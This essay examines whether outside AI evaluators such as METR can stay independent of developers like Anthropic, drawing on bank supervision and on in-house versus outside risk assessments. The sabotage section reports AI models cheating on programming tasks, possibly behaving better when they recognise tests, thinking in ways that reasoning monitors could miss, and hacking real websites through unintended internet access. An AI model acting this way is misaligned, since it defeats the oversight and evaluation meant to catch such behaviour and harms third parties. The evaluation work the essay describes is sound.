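Evaluators need a reputation for impartiality, and METR has done more than most to protect its own. It relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading developers. Apollo Research generally charges the companies it assesses a market-rate fee, but it refuses work whose pay depends on the result and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company.

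METR accepts free tokens, the units of text developers use to price the use of their models. Its conflict of interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments.

METR itself has provided the most persuasive evidence that its position affects its work. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models and a good deal of private information, but had no right to approve its public report. METR considered this lack of approval rights an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

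METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. Four companies took part, but readers cannot tell whether another withdrew because it disliked what METR was finding. METR also wrote that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main question.

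A careful researcher might leave out a weak, marginal claim for good scientific reasons, but a flattering claim of the same quality might have stayed in. METR stands by its conclusions, and few companies or evaluators are this frank about how they reached theirs. Still, an outside evaluator not employed by the developer seems to have felt some of the pressure that an employee feels.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, went much further that September. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges answers with a flat no and gives four reasons.

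The first objection is that external evaluators can have social ties to the developers' staff. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant could not normally audit someone she had lived with or dated. The objection is serious, because forensic experts in the study by Murrie and colleagues shifted their scores after 15 minutes with a lawyer, and friends spend much more time together than that. But former employees of AI companies can also be critical of them. Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, left OpenAI because he found it hard to publish good research there.

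Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. The third objection concerns money. Free tokens can be worth millions of dollars, and METR has indirect links to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR grew, and later a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the funder expected the money it gave RAND to reach METR but admits being unable to prove it.

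METR has since become less dependent on any one link in this long chain. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Its *Careers* page advertises base pay competitive with the top AI companies, although METR has no shares to offer, so Gyges's remark that its staff draw "non-profit salaries" needs qualifying. With the new funding, METR could probably afford to buy some of the tokens it now gets free, but developers do not sell access to unreleased models.

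Gyges's last objection is therefore the strongest, although Gyges ranks it as the least important. Anthropic can ask METR to leave whenever it likes. Doing so would cause Anthropic some harm, because it has announced the arrangement and people would ask why METR had left. A company that silently left the spring pilot would have avoided that harm. But Anthropic can also influence METR without expelling anyone, by answering questions slowly or offering the next project to someone else.

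The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent work. METR helped to write it, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman finds large gaps in the standard. According to Bak-Coleman, it checks for current employment at the developer but not for recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also finds that it is lenient about ties through family and friends, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

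A better standard could close most of these gaps by including more questions, but Bak-Coleman notes that it could not stop an evaluator from hoping the developer will invite her back.

### The comparison with bank examiners

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic repeated the comparison when it gave METR access. Gyges calls it a malicious lie. The comparison is certainly misleading about how much power the evaluators have, but experience in banking suggests that power does less to keep supervisors independent than Gyges implies.

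METR's staff have none of the powers that US law gives national bank examiners and the regulators they work for. Examiners can investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. The regulators can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its executives. Anthropic could also hire one of METR's staff far more easily than a bank could hire a senior examiner who recently oversaw it, because the examiner must first wait a year after leaving the government.

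METR can take its findings to the public, which is an advantage over bank examiners. Their findings are confidential, so depositors and investors do not learn what the examiners think of a bank. But METR lacks the examiners' power, so its findings matter only if customers, directors or politicians act on them.

METR's team at Anthropic also looks less small when compared with teams of bank examiners. The New York Times reported in May 2012 that about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase, then the largest US bank, which had about 260,000 employees. That is one examiner for every 2,400 employees, whereas METR's six people at Anthropic amount to one for every 900. JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion that year through a trading unit where neither agency had stationed anyone. A team's usefulness therefore depends on where it looks as well as on its size.

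The best-known evidence on resident examiners comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the biggest US banks. After the financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. Seeking consensus tended to weaken their findings. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

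Beim recommended hiring outspoken specialists. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and they dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. The Fed denied that her findings were the reason, and Goldman said it did have a policy.

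Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on in 2014. In one, after a meeting about a deal that a senior supervisor had described as legal but shady, an examiner worried that pressing Goldman too hard might discourage it from volunteering information. These examiners could demand information by law, and Goldman could not send them away. They still valued the bank's goodwill, much as METR values Anthropic's, because people who work inside a company every day find it easier to ask for information than to demand it.

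A court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the law protected examiners who reported possible violations of a law or regulation, and the Fed's guidance was neither. An in-house evaluator in California might face a similar obstacle if her employer's safety framework is vague.

Segarra's case is only one example, and the two sides dispute it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) provides stronger evidence from US banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn. The law fixes the rotation, so a bank cannot choose the gentler examiner for a difficult year. Both examiners use the same rating scale, and the researchers could compare their ratings of the same bank about a year apart.

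Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners, so strictness changed how banks behaved. More banks failed in states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones. The researchers found no sign that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of jobs there. State regulators gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources.

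That result is some evidence against critics' view that future jobs are the main danger, though AI developers pay far more than local banks. It also suggests a way to test outside evaluators. If METR and another organisation took turns evaluating the same developer, on a schedule the developer did not control, a lasting difference in how severe their findings were would show that one was too lenient or the other too harsh. Nobody can make that comparison while each evaluator negotiates its own access and studies a different question.

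### Government evaluators inside AI developers

Some members of Congress want to give embedded evaluators the legal backing that METR lacks. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI developers, Transformer reported in December 2026. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would set up a regulator with the same power. None of the three had become law by early December.

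Under the SAFE AI draft, a developer could not end the arrangement because it disliked a report, and the evaluator could report to someone able to stop a launch. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after the law passes. If major models keep coming out roughly every 110 days, about five will be released before the first evaluator arrives.

State bank examiners were lenient partly because they cared about the local economy. The US Commerce Department could create a similar conflict, because it exists to promote American business. An evaluator who reported to it could be safe from the developer's displeasure and still have superiors who wanted the launch to go ahead.

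## In-house and outside assessments of the same questions

Several times since 2025, outsiders have examined a question that a developer's own employees had already answered. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether employment skews findings, because they concern real models rather than an invented company or court case. Most involve Anthropic, which has let METR read unpublished versions of its safety reports.

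In-house and outside assessments can differ in evidence, judgement or presentation. An outsider who never learns that an uplift trial had only 40 volunteers has different evidence from the company. If both sides see 11 successes against 6, and one finds the result alarming while the other calls it noise, they differ in judgement. If both find it alarming but the company puts it in an appendix, they differ only in presentation. Judgement and presentation are better places to look for the employer's influence, because a gap in evidence may mean only that the outsider had too little access.

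### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic calls this a potential early warning. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company planned to finish several safeguards by then, including complete logs of its critical AI development work. If Anthropic had announced in August 2026 that it had reached the threshold, people would have asked whether those safeguards were ready.

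In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite and gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic did admit some doubt in the public version; SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

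The company had the same evidence when it wrote both versions, so the versions differ in presentation. Anthropic can fairly keep its training data from rivals, but learning that Anthropic might have passed its own threshold would probably not help a rival build a better model.

METR, which read the private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's judgement was therefore close to the one in Anthropic's private version, and its complaint was mainly about what the public got to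 read.

METR's November assessment used newer data and relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analysis methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

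Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and faster progress on those may not mean equally fast progress on open-ended work.

It is unclear from these figures whether the company had crossed a threshold of 2. If the confidence interval is treated loosely as a range of probabilities, the chance that the true rate was above 2 is roughly 40%. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Counting only that share, the rate would be 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.7 times the earlier one.

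Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold, since progress had about doubled and AI was probably the main reason. Someone who reads the rule as counting only AI's share of that increase could accept the same numbers and disagree. That narrower reading would suit a company whose safeguards were unfinished, but Anthropic did not hold to it for long. In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for the stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

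### Access or employment

Access to data seems to have mattered more than who employed the evaluators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal data, their estimate came close to the company's private one, although their employer had not changed. They might have absorbed the views of the people they worked among for eleven weeks. But METR's conclusion was less convenient for Anthropic than the company's own public wording, so that is not the obvious explanation.

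Outsiders have also suspected insiders of exaggerating. Anthropic reported that its staff thought Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that the model was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. By October, staff in informal polls on the company's chat system put the speed-up from their best internal model at about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

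A 12-fold speed-up in people's work can be consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, because new methods also depend on experiments, which need computing power. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so people have to work four times as fast to double it. Cotra adds that good ideas get harder to find, and estimates that Anthropic's researchers would by now need to work about ten times as fast to double the pace. That is surprisingly close to the poll results, though her assumptions allow a much higher or lower figure.

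Outsiders also disagree among themselves. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, and calculated that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He noted that others at METR disagreed. Not all of METR's team agreed with the November estimate either, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. A difference between a developer's estimate and an outside evaluator's is therefore weak evidence of bias unless it is larger than the differences within each group.

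### What readers can no longer check

Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence from the published assessment. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down.

Readers can still examine the benchmark trend, but they can't examine METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up, or judge whether shortages of computing power or good ideas will soon slow it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one.

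Scores from unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. As Mowshowitz explains, someone who looked only at public models could make that argument. Their release dates are also a poor guide to when Anthropic's researchers began to use the models.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and now Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the redacted details could help other companies go faster. His agreement is some reassurance that METR did not misread the data, though he works for the company that decided what to redact.

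Anthropic also influenced which questions METR answered. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to suppress, but the public lost a chance to see evidence that a safety-minded company might want to provide. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

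Outsiders have sometimes supported a claim that Anthropic could not prove in public. When Mythos Preview did much better than expected, the company relied on interviews with the people involved to attribute the gains it could identify to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling this the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". METR later judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account but doesn't confirm its details.

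### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

Anthropic has also written reports on whether its models might sabotage its work or other people's, for example by hiding flaws in code or spoiling safety research. Two groups reviewed the reports: Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, employees who look for holes in the company's safety arguments, and METR, an outside organization. METR read drafts of the internal reviews before it finished its own, so agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

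In 2025 Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but found a weakness in the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on the idea that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write out a simple thought, such as recognising that it was being tested, so monitors that read its reasoning could miss it. Anthropic and METR had much the same evidence on this point but judged it differently.

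An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems with Anthropic's report. Anthropic fixed many of them as it revised the report, and the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant problems. A reader who sees only the published review cannot tell how much the first draft of the report overstated.

METR dealt with this in 2026 by publishing two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one for each version that Anthropic sent it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It rated 15 of the report's claims on the quality of the reasoning and on whether it agreed with them:

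| METR's view of the claim | Reasoning sufficient | Significant problems in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 8 | 2 |
| Mostly agreed | 0 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |

METR did not reject any of the claims, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind nearly half of them. It was unsure about one claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise many of the tests as artificial, and so might behave better in them. It also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks.

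The clearest difference in presentation concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card but not in the sentence METR was reviewing. METR thought the sentence somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured the five.

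They may have misunderstood the question. But if the company questioned only the people who gave the worrying answer, it could not have found mistakes among the reassuring answers. The survey was also too small to be strong evidence. Even if the 16 were a random sample of staff and had all answered no from the start, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed.

Anthropic's evaluators were more candid with METR in private than the company was in its report, but not every omission favoured the company. They told METR that one experiment was flawed and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of covert sabotage than the report stated. They also said that a scan of training tasks for dangerous incentives had failed on 4% of them. People had done a basic check of those tasks and found nothing more worrying in them. METR dropped or downgraded several objections after such exchanges.

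METR was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, finding that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The company had counted one missing survey answer as a no, and had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the company's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field.

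Some of that reassurance came only after Anthropic had released the model. METR likewise wrote that it would have been less confident that the risk of sabotage was low if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's managers did not have those weeks of experience when they decided to release the model, so METR's later agreement does not show that an outsider would have approved the release on the evidence available at the time.

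In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

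An outsider who worked from the company's own account would have missed such a failure too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report to review the August assessment. Anthropic checked the text and redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but their review still lacked any evidence that Anthropic had not found. Outside tests of developers' internal monitoring, including METR's at OpenAI and Anthropic, also found gaps in 2026.

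### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other company's public models. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the tests, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests. It also reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, a finding that was not in its commercial interest. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but made more mistakes.

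These evaluators were not independent, because they worked for a competitor of the company whose models they tested and had a reason to find fault. Each company also had a reason to be polite, because the other was about to publish a report on its models. Some findings favoured the other company's models, which suggests that employment did not decide every result, but these findings came from companies that had volunteered for the exercise.

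The exercise could in principle reveal bias in the choice of tests. If evaluators pick tests that suit their employer's models, Claude should compare more favorably with OpenAI's models on Anthropic's tests than on OpenAI's. But companies also train their models to avoid the failures they test for, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. The two companies also tested different things and did not aim for an exact comparison. Their results differ mainly in the evidence collected, so the exercise provides little information about whether the evaluators would have judged the same results differently.

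### What a better comparison would need

Nearly all of these cases involve one developer and one outside evaluator. Anthropic chose to give METR access, and a company with worse practices would have more reason to refuse. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not by the time the company published it. METR also depends on developers' goodwill, so it may have been gentler than an outsider with a legal right to the same information.

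There is also no agreed right answer to check either side against. Suppose Anthropic puts the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at 1% and METR puts it at 5%. If no catastrophe happens, both can feel vindicated, because both thought that was the most likely outcome. Assessors could be scored sooner on less dramatic predictions, such as how fast benchmark scores will rise over the next three months or whether a model can finish a particular research task by a given date.

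For a fair comparison, in-house and outside teams would need the same evidence. They would have to record their conclusions before seeing each other's, and publish those first versions even if they later changed their minds. A regulator or another outside body would choose the developers and the reports, so that developers could not select themselves. At least two in-house teams and two outside teams would assess each report, to show how much teams on the same side normally disagree.

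The comparison would also need far more cases. If in-house evaluators were moderately more lenient than outsiders, by 0.4 standard deviations of the difference between their ratings, researchers would need about 50 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Five developers each publishing two reports a year would take five years to produce that many. Comparing individual claims would be quicker, since METR rated 15 in its review of Opus 4.6 alone, but claims in the same report share authors and evidence, so 15 of them would provide much less information than 15 separate reports.
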